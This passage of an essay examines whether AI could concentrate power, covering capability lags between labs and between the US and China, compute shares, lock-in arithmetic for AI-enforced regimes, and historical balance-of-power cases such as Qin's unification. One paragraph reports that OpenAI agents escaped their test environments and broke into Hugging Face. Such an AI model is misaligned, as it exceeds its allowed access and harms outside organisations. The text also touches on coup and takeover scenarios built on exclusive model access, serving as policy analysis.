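The leading American companies are close together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the true order of the four American companies could easily be different. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the four points between Meta and OpenAI would take about four months to gain.

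A ranking from late November shows a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, partly in ways that lowered Chinese scores, so these figures do not show how much the gap grew during the year.

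### How long followers take to catch up

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. The lag between them shows how quickly a capability spreads beyond the few companies that first have it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

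Epoch thinks its method may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. The index also leaves out any model without enough public results, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

The lag is similar on hacking tasks. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6,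 released in February.

The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI estimates that one of these, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker would face. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underrated them.

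These results describe how long followers took to match models that are already several months old. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open models will match them. An October summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. Epoch used its own index, which may explain why its figure differs from AISI's.

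A follower six months behind the leader can still do it serious harm, which gives weaker states some means of resistance. The same Epoch page reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

### Is China three per cent or eight months behind?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these lags are also some evidence of how far China is behind. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on benchmarks in five fields and found it about eight months behind the American frontier.

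Other reports make the gap sound trivial. Stanford University's annual AI Index found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to Fortune (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Bloomberg figure is based on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles.

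Such percentages are hard to interpret. Stanford's figure uses ratings from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and these ratings have an arbitrary zero point. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The two scores differ by 3%, but DeepSeek's was about 14% further from a perfect score. As models approach a perfect score, the gap between them must shrink even if one is still much better at harder work. The estimates in months are more useful here because they show how long a lead lasts.

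China's lag behind the United States may now be growing. According to a forecast in Tom's Hardware, it could reach nine months, up from three to six. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies have also made it harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. DeepSeek, however, is trying to avoid the chip restrictions by switching to Chinese chips.

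### Who has the computing power

Computing power is far less evenly divided between countries than capability is, although several companies share the American portion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

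| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | probably under half of Google's 4 to 5 million |
| Meta's AI lab | part of Meta's 2.3 million |

The world had perhaps 16 million in operation, so these five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest served cloud customers and smaller AI companies, or ran the systems that determine what people see on social media.

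The leaders' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power has increased about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. Epoch calculates that two companies with 20% of the total would have about 80% within five years if they kept growing that much faster than everyone else. Epoch doubts this growth could continue unless the economy were transformed, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year.

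OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. A developer that tried to seize power would need its suppliers to keep renting it chips, at least until it owned enough of its own.

The imbalance between countries is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of the computing power and China 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Avi Parrack's Forethought article *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (October 2026) puts the ratio at about 9 to 1. RAND and Parrack may count chips differently, so the higher ratio does not establish that the American lead has grown.

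China could offset part of this by pooling its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that success in AI depends on how much computing power a single project has, and puts DeepSeek's share of the world total at barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts to combine most of its chips in one national project. But OpenAI had an estimated 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, about the same share RAND had estimated for all of China earlier that year. A Chinese national project might therefore match one American company, but China would have to give up nearly everything else it does with AI.

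China's strength is in physical industry. Fortune reports that China installs more than 295,000 industrial robots a year, compared with 34,200 in the United States. Davidson's argument about one country outgrowing the rest requires AI to automate physical work, so China may be better placed for that automation than its share of chips suggests.

### A lead in months and a lead in chips

A lead in months is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. A lead in chips lets a country run more copies of a model and do more experiments. If Chinese spies stole the best American model tomorrow, they would erase a lead of several months, but the United States could still run nine copies for every one in China. Parrack thinks the United States can't rely on its lead in months, because American companies are not on course to secure their models against a determined state.

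A shortage of chips takes longer to make up. If China's stock of chips tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, China would need two years to reach the present American level, and by then the United States would probably have moved further ahead. RAND points out that American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models. They can use the rest to try more approaches, support more companies and sell AI services abroad, so China could match the best American model and still have much less influence.

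Parrack concludes that the United States has a large enough lead to slow its research for safety. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine units. If the United States used the same amount for research, it would have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times as much as China. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the ratio would still be 14. However, if one side could build a weapon that nobody can counter, getting it a few months earlier might matter more than having nine times as many chips.

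More chips also make research faster, but with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If this were the only difference, a four-month lag would grow to almost ten months within a year. But the average lag in Epoch's data was only about a month longer in early 2026 than in the preceding three years. Either the speed advantage is smaller than Parrack thinks, or followers make up for most of it in other ways.

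Copying is one likely way that followers keep up with the leaders. In an April newsletter, Epoch AI explains that a new technique narrows the gap only if it helps companies with few chips more than those with many. A technique that helps both equally leaves a tenfold difference in computing power unchanged. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can narrow the gap because only a follower has a better model to learn from. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have excellent researchers and have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the controls, and several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

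Computing power may also be starting to matter more. James Tillman, another Forethought writer, divides models into two kinds. The first stops improving once it uses more computing power on a task than it did in training, while the second keeps improving. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have been the first kind. Tillman believes that companies began to build the second kind only within the past year, and perhaps only for fields such as mathematics and hacking, where progress is easy to recognise. With such a model, a rich company could spend thousands of times the usual amount on one important problem. A rival with the same model but fewer chips could not, so two companies could have equal scores on an ordinary benchmark but very unequal abilities.

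### What outsiders cannot use

Public rankings also omit models that developers have not released. Epoch's data list an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and give no score for it. If the best open model is four months behind the best released one, and the released model's developer has used a better model internally for three months, the real lag is about seven months.

This difference grew in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a successor. These restrictions keep dangerous tools away from criminals, but they also give a few companies and their chosen partners abilities that nobody else has. Forethought's coup scenario depends on this kind of exclusive access.

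A cancelled release does not necessarily give the developer a secret advantage. OpenAI has also paused some of its own training, and a model too unreliable to sell may not be reliable enough to use in a plot either. But internal systems can affect the world before outsiders can use them. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents.

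### Does AI already speed up AI research?

If AI speeds up research mainly for those who have the best AI, existing leads should grow. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI developers. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

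A rise in Claude's share of the work does not automatically make research faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 26% less time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining work would increase this speedup, while waiting for experiments to finish would reduce it. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of development, despite the steep rise in Claude's share.

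Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists among its aims giving governments and the public better information about automated AI research. It also recommends extending the American lead over China, partly to gain time to manage the risks.

### Which view the figures support

Since 2023, followers' measured lags behind the leaders have mostly been between three and ten months, and several American companies remain close to the front. So far, the lags are more consistent with Hanson's view, in which the technology spreads and lags stay short even as models improve, than with power becoming concentrated through AI. If power were concentrating, followers' lags should be growing and the leaders should be making more use of systems that nobody else can obtain.

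The evidence for concentration is newer. China may have fallen further behind in late 2026, developers are withholding some models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are using a growing share of computing power. The American lead in chips is already large, but it favours the country, which has several strong developers, more than any one of them. Divided power would be in greater danger if the government or a single company gained control of most of those chips.

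Lags in months could also hide a growing lead, because the same few months are worth more when progress is faster.

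## Whether rule by a single power would last

If the leader's advantage kept growing, one power might end up controlling the world. Trade between value systems could still begin later if that control broke down. Bostrom thinks such a power, which he calls a singleton, might never lose control. Past dictators have expected their regimes to be permanent, but Hitler's promised thousand-year reich lasted only twelve years.

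### How rulers have lost power

Dictatorships and empires have mostly ended in a few ways. The ruler dies and a successor changes course, or his ministers and generals overthrow him. Sometimes his subjects revolt or a foreign army defeats him. New technology can also undermine an old order by spreading ideas or by strengthening groups that used to be weak.

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count leaves out natural deaths, elections and hereditary successions. He could establish the cause for 303 of them.

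| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overthrow by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are so dangerous to a dictator because no court can enforce his deals with them, which leaves the threat to remove him as their only protection. But a dictator who gets away with several small grabs for power may become too strong for his allies to threaten. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and something other than his allies usually ends his rule. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein and an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

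Autocracy often continues after a leader falls. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by its formal or informal rules about who can lead and who influences policy. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. Iran, for example, has had two very different regimes since 1925, a monarchy and then rule by clerics, with no democracy in between. A series of dictators is hardly better for trade between value systems than a single one, because none of them needs to bargain with anyone.

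In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession is the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and still ruled until they died. Later leaders then changed the system from the top. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. Gorbachev began with moderate reforms but lost control of them.

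Caplan thinks these leaders softened their regimes largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this from its future leaders by closing its borders, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. A totalitarian world state would avoid this dilemma because its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate without risking invasion.

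Caplan puts the chance that such a state will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000 at 5%. His estimate would rise to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and drop to 0.1% if the number did not fall at all. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. All these figures are guesses, but the gap between 25% and 0.1% shows how important Caplan thinks other countries are as a check. The figures also leave out milder forms of rule by a single power, which could prevent trade just as effectively.

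### What AI would do to each of these causes

AI could remove death as a limit on a ruler's time in office. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine developed with AI's help might also stop biological ageing.

A longer life would not be enough by itself to make a dictator's rule last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators fall to something else before they grow old, so this finding need not conflict with Caplan's emphasis on succession. Immortality matters most to a ruler who has already eliminated the other dangers. Suppose a ruler faces five separate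 dangers, each with a 2% chance of ending his rule in any year. He will last about ten years on average. If he eliminates one danger, he will last about 13 years, and if he eliminates four, 50 years. If he eliminates all five, his rule has no expected end.

Obedient AI would reduce the threat from insiders more than any other threat to a ruler. If his soldiers, officials and engineers were all machines that did what he wanted, he would have no allies who could turn on him. He would be an established autocrat from the start, without having to spend years taking power from his allies.

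Revolt would also become harder, because a separate AI system could watch each person. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting enough chips to match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold fall in price would bring this down to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues report that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade in the past. A dominant government might not need to watch everyone, since it could concentrate on people able to build terrible weapons or leave for space.

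MacAskill thinks a future dictator may have little need for a secret police, because a population designed to approve of its ruler would have no wish to rebel. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences. Parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of biological children too.

A singleton has no outside rivals by definition, at least until it meets an alien civilisation, but new technology could still disrupt it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and a later invention might similarly help a rival to the official ideology spread. This danger would end at what MacAskill calls technological maturity, when society has discovered nearly everything it could. A cautious ruler could also end it sooner by stopping research. Caplan points out that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the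 changes that would weaken the regime.

### A constitution enforced by machines

A ruler who removed all these dangers would still have to keep his AI systems pursuing his goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how an institution built from AGI systems might do this for millions of years.

A world government could train an AGI to uphold its constitution, then build all its police and military AI to obey that constitution and to consult the AGI whenever the meaning was unclear. The constitution could include more than a short written text, because the AGI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders and remember every answer. If scientists learned to copy human brains into computers, the founders could leave copies of themselves to answer questions.

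The government would store the AGI in many places, so that a fire or an earthquake could not destroy every copy. Stored data can also decay, but computers can repair it by comparing copies and going with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. More efficient error correction needs much less storage.

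Even if the original AGI is stored perfectly, an AI system in use has to learn, and its goals might shift as it does. One that had governed a province for a century would have absorbed a huge amount of information. The government could therefore restart the original AGI and have it question the governor, test it in simulated crises and perhaps inspect its internal computations. To settle an important new case, the government could brief several fresh copies of the original in different ways and see whether they agreed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagreed about their constitution.

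Aligning an AI with a goal should be easier for this purpose than for many others, because human-level AI would be enough. The AI could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant government could ban any competing system. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing. They think it more likely than not that stability for a trillion years is also feasible, unless aliens interfere. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to attempt it.

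### The arithmetic of survival

Even a very small yearly risk of losing power will eventually end a regime. If that risk is *r* every year, the chance of still holding power after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, a regime has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and only a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

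The result is very different if the ruler keeps becoming more secure. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. Suppose its risk of losing power is 10% in the first term, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is then:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

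The risks in all the terms add up to no more than 20%, however many terms there are, so the government's chance of survival never falls below about 81%. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed at which a rocket will never fall back to Earth even though gravity keeps pulling on it. A government could likewise be on course for permanent rule long before it had the technology to guarantee that rule.

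This requires the government to cut its yearly risk of falling to about a quarter of its previous level with each new term, since a 10% risk over 10 years is about 1% a year and a 5% risk over 20 years is about 0.25% a year. If it only halves the yearly risk while the terms double in length, the risk per term stays at about 10% and the government will eventually fall. The table compares these cases with a constant yearly risk of 0.1%.

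| Years in power | Constant yearly risk of 0.1% | Risk per term halves from 10% | Risk per term stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 310 | 73% | 82% | 59% |
| 10,230 | 0.004% | 81% | 35% |
| 10.5 million | almost 0 | 81% | 12% |

The last column shows that a ruler who never reached escape velocity could still do lasting damage, with a one in eight chance of ruling for more than 10 million years. The middle column probably overstates a regime's chances of surviving in the very long run, because some risks may never disappear. A fixed risk of one in a million per year, for example, would end a regime after about a million years on average.

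Rulers might start down this path without planning to rule for ever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could bring as much upheaval in a few years as people now see in a lifetime. Leaders who only wanted to be safe until they died might therefore have to make their institutions far more stable than today's, and making them slightly more stable still might then take very little effort. They would not need to decide at the start which values to preserve. People who are not tyrants could also reach escape velocity. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have done so with some of their liberal ideas, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those ideas into AI-enforced institutions.

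The same calculation applies to a plural order. Suppose a plural order has a 0.1% chance each year of collapsing into a singleton. If singletons never break up, there is a 63% chance that one will form within 1,000 years, and one will almost certainly form eventually. If singletons also have a 0.1% chance of breaking up each year, the world will be plural about half the time in the long run. If their yearly chance of breaking up is only 0.001%, the world will be plural about 1% of the time. A plural order can therefore last only if it too becomes more secure, perhaps through treaties that AI enforces.

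### Where the machinery could fail

Comparing copies corrects an error only if most of the copies don't share it. If the original AGI misunderstood the founders, every stored copy would have the same misunderstanding, and a vote among them would confirm it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a complicated goal. But a serious alignment failure might not help trade either. Finnveden and colleagues think it would likely lead to rule by misaligned AI, which could be just as permanent.

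The constitution could also become hard to apply. Suppose it promises every person one vote, and a citizen then makes a million digital copies of herself. A freshly loaded judge from the founding era would have to learn about digital minds before it could decide how many votes she gets. The more it learned, the less certain anyone could be that it still judged as the founders would have. Judges that learned the same facts in a different order might disagree. A single official interpreter could settle the dispute, but whoever controlled what it heard would have great influence over the law.

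A government that wanted to protect its values could forbid troublesome questions, keep its AI systems away from unsettling arguments and, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy. This might work, but the loss could be enormous, because a government that stopped philosophical inquiry would probably never learn how best to use distant galaxies. If it allowed inquiry to continue, its values might change. Finnveden and colleagues accept that institutions that keep reflecting might all arrive at similar values, in which case only those that refused to reflect could preserve whatever values they liked.

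MacAskill's government of Stalins has another weakness. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that copies of one person can come into conflict because people partly want things for themselves. A thousand Stalins might agree about communism and still disagree about which of them should be in charge. Like the insiders in Svolik's data, they would then have no higher authority to enforce any agreement between them. AI systems designed to care only about the constitution should be less likely to split, but a flaw in their design could still divide them.

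Centralised control may also be easier to sabotage. Among threats from inside, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since one successful attack might cause problems everywhere at once. If all the police robots run on the same software, a rebel who finds one flaw could disable the whole force. Using several kinds of software would reduce this risk but make it harder to be sure that every system had the same goal.

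An immortal ruler might change his mind about keeping power. He might get bored with it, grow kinder, or decide after centuries of thought that other people should own some of the galaxies. If the chance of this were 0.1% a year, he would have a 63% chance of giving up power within 1,000 years. MacAskill allows that a dictator may step down or reflect deeply, but thinks dictatorship makes such reflection less likely. Technology may let people lock in their own beliefs. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith, and a dictator could make himself unable to lose his wish to rule. His yearly chance of changing his mind would then be almost zero.

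Distance is a problem only for a ruler who wants to direct everything himself. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a governor on the far side who asked for instructions could wait 200,000 years for a reply. The ruler could instead send a copy of the original AGI with every ship, along with rules for settling disputes when two colonies met. Finnveden and colleagues think this could keep values constant across many galaxies, even if no message could travel between them. The colonies might behave like separate states, but they would all have the same values.

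### Lasting rule and lasting values

Those colonies show that values can last without central rule. A central power can also last while the values of the people under it change. For example, a world court that only protected property could last a million years while the owners traded and kept revising their moral views.

Lasting values threaten moral trade more than a lasting regime does. Suppose a dictator rules for 50 years and designs the next generation to share his values, then dies, and his empire splits into a hundred countries. The regime would be gone, but everyone would still want what the dictator wanted, so moral trade would remain impossible. MacAskill also thinks that the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives.

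If a single ruler kept everything for himself, changes in his values would not help much, because there would still be no second party to trade with. He might eventually adopt correct values, but this is unlikely. If one person in 10,000 has such values, even a hundred successive rulers with independent values would have only about a 1% chance of including one. That ruler could do much good only if there were still galaxies left to assign when she came to power.

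A lasting ruler therefore blocks trade only while refusing to let others own things and use them freely. But if the ruler imposes uniform values, those can block trade long after the ruler is gone, and imposing them may not take long. Even a ruler with a 10% risk of losing power each year has a 35% chance of keeping it for ten years. If AI speeds up technology as much as MacAskill expects, ten years could be long enough to design the next generation or give away the galaxies.

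## What the history of state systems shows

To rule the world for centuries, someone would first have to overcome every state that would rather stay independent. States have resisted conquest for several thousand years, and scholars disagree about how often they succeed. Waltz, the main theorist of balancing, wrote that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Bostrom sees a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to ever larger political units, and expects it to end in a single one.

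### How often balance has held

Waltz's theory grew out of the history of modern Europe, so European evidence is a poor test of whether it holds everywhere. Nine scholars therefore studied other systems in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book's eight case studies cover the Assyrian empire and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

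No empire has ever ruled all its neighbours. Even Rome at its height faced tribes in Scotland and Germany and the advanced Parthian Empire. Kaufman and colleagues therefore needed a rule for deciding when a system had stopped being divided. They use a scale from anarchy, where no state controls another, through several degrees of control to a single empire. They class a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Their book also counts the decades that systems spent with one, two or more leading powers, using a larger dataset that covers most of known international history.

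In the case studies, one state usually came to dominate. The 2008 blog post *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History*, a reader's summary of the book, instead gives the overall finding that balancing played a role only about half of the time. That figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show whether states in the other half did not try to balance or tried and lost. Either way, balance was much less reliable than Waltz claimed.

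Weaker states often band together. Motin (2024) examined three systems, each with three great powers: the Greek kingdoms of the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms of the third century AD, and China again in the sixth century. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. But when one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race for the spoils. None of these systems stayed divided. Rome eventually absorbed the Greek kingdoms, and new dynasties reunited China in 280 and 589.

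In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Daniel Nexon gave his conclusions from reviewing four books on the subject. He thinks the evidence rules out the strong versions of the theory. A weak version might survive, in which states face the pressures Waltz described but the system does not necessarily end up balanced.

The eight case studies are also not independent. Three of them concern Greece and Rome, two concern East Asia, and the editors chose all of them because they lay outside modern Europe. Even eight independent systems would be weak evidence of how likely a system is to come under one state. If each had an even chance of doing so, six or more would still do so 14% of the time.

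Dominance in these studies also does not always mean what Bostrom means by a singleton. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy. Korea and Vietnam acknowledged the supremacy of Ming China but had their own kings and laws. Different value systems could still trade under that kind of order.

### Why balancing failed

States threatened by a rising power often leave others to resist it. Distant states can wait, while neighboring ones may decide that submitting is safer than fighting a war they would probably lose. The rising power can encourage both waiting and submission by offering some of its enemies a share of the gains.

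States also often disagreed about whom to fear. Several powers might be trying to dominate the system at once, and stopping one could clear the way for another. A nearby rival could look more dangerous than a stronger state far away, even if the distant state would eventually conquer both neighbors.

A threatened state could instead copy whatever made the leader strong, but reforms that give a government more soldiers and revenue usually take something away from powerful people inside the country. Those people resist, so the state may not reform even when its survival depends on it.

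Finally, conquest sometimes gave a state the resources to conquer more. Suppose one of seven states, each with a strength of 1, conquers three others. If it can use all their resources, its strength is 4 and the remaining three have 3 between them, so even a perfect alliance can't match it. If it can use only a fifth of their resources, its strength is 1.6 and the alliance is still nearly twice as strong. How well an empire can govern conquered land therefore decides whether each victory makes the next one easier.

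### How Qin conquered its rivals

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui shows that all four of these problems arose in ancient China. She compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815.

At first China's state system behaved as Waltz would expect. An alliance stopped the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and the state of Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overreached, and its neighbour Yue conquered Wu in 473. Wei tried to subjugate its neighbours in the following century and suffered decisive defeats. Someone writing in 360 BC could have looked back on almost three centuries in which every bid for dominance had failed. Europe's great powers have formed a single system since about 1495, so their system has lasted only about a century longer than China's did before it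 ended.

Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker great powers until it began a series of reforms in 356 BC. It removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. Its administration reached through counties, townships and villages to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, then taxed away almost everything he produced above subsistence. All men owed military service, and the state rewarded victory with land and honours and punished desertion with torture or death. Other states had tried many of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

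Between 656 and 357 BC, Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95, and it won 47 of those 51. Alliances responded to only eight of its attacks. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it but didn't stop its rise. Its six rivals fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded them while they were fighting.

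For a long time, Qin was not clearly the main threat. The state of Qi was stronger until 288 BC, and the other states joined forces to crush Qi in 284. Qin stood out as the main threat only after that, and by then its remaining rivals were much weaker.

Qin also used deceit to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (one *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. The king did so, and Qin handed over six. When he attacked in revenge, Qin beat him, and Qi did not help him. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance collapsed.

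Qin held about half the territory in the system by 257 BC. It conquered its last six rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BC. These states were easier to absorb because they had built their own orderly administrations, which Qin could turn into new prefectures and counties. Qin had also killed many defeated soldiers so that its enemies could not recover.

China's unification seems to have hurt at least one unusual moral movement, the Mohists. During the centuries of division, they taught impartial concern for all people and helped small states defend besieged cities. The movement faded after the conquest, though historians disagree about why. Wandering thinkers had been able to seek patronage from many rulers who competed for talent, but after unification there was only one court.

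### Why nobody reunited Europe

Europe's would-be conquerors raised armies and money differently. Hui argues that this weakened them over time, even when it brought quick results.

| Task | Qin | France and the Habsburgs after 1495 |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an army | Conscripts from its own population | Mercenaries supplied by private contractors |
| Raising money | Direct taxes on registered households | Loans, with future taxes signed over to lenders |
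| Filling offices | Appointment on merit | Sale to people who could pay |

Mercenaries were expensive and often mutinied when their pay was late. Lenders took control of years of future taxes, so every war left less revenue for the next. The French and Habsburg rulers were constantly close to bankruptcy, and most wars ended with borders roughly where they had been. Hui describes the result as a balance of weaknesses. Neither side could mobilise its own people well enough to fully defeat the other, or govern foreign territory well enough to profit from it.

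The French Revolution ended many of these arrangements, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent by 1810. But unlike Qin, he depended on allies for troops. Half of the 600,000 troops he assembled to invade Russia in 1812 came from allies who could desert him. Qin raised an army of the same size against Chu entirely from its own population, although all the Chinese states together had only about 20 million people and France alone had perhaps 25 million. Napoleon's methods were also so new that they alarmed everyone at once, and Britain had enough credit to pay his allies to change sides.

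If Hui is right, Europe's division depended partly on bad institutions that its rulers could have replaced earlier. Charles VII of France created a standing army in 1445 and raised taxes sharply, but he kept using mercenaries and selling offices, and his successors relied on those easier methods. We can't test what would have happened if they had not. Some historians explain Napoleon's defeat by overexpansion rather than by balancing or institutions. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutrals and allies too, so success depends on attacking them in the right order.

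Other scholars put more weight on geography. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel compares regions by the share of their population that lived under the largest state. In Europe the share fell after Rome collapsed and never returned to its Roman level, while in East Asia one state repeatedly came to rule most people. Scheidel attributes part of this difference to the Eurasian steppe. Its mounted armies constantly threatened northern China, which gave people there more reason to support a large state than people in western Europe had.

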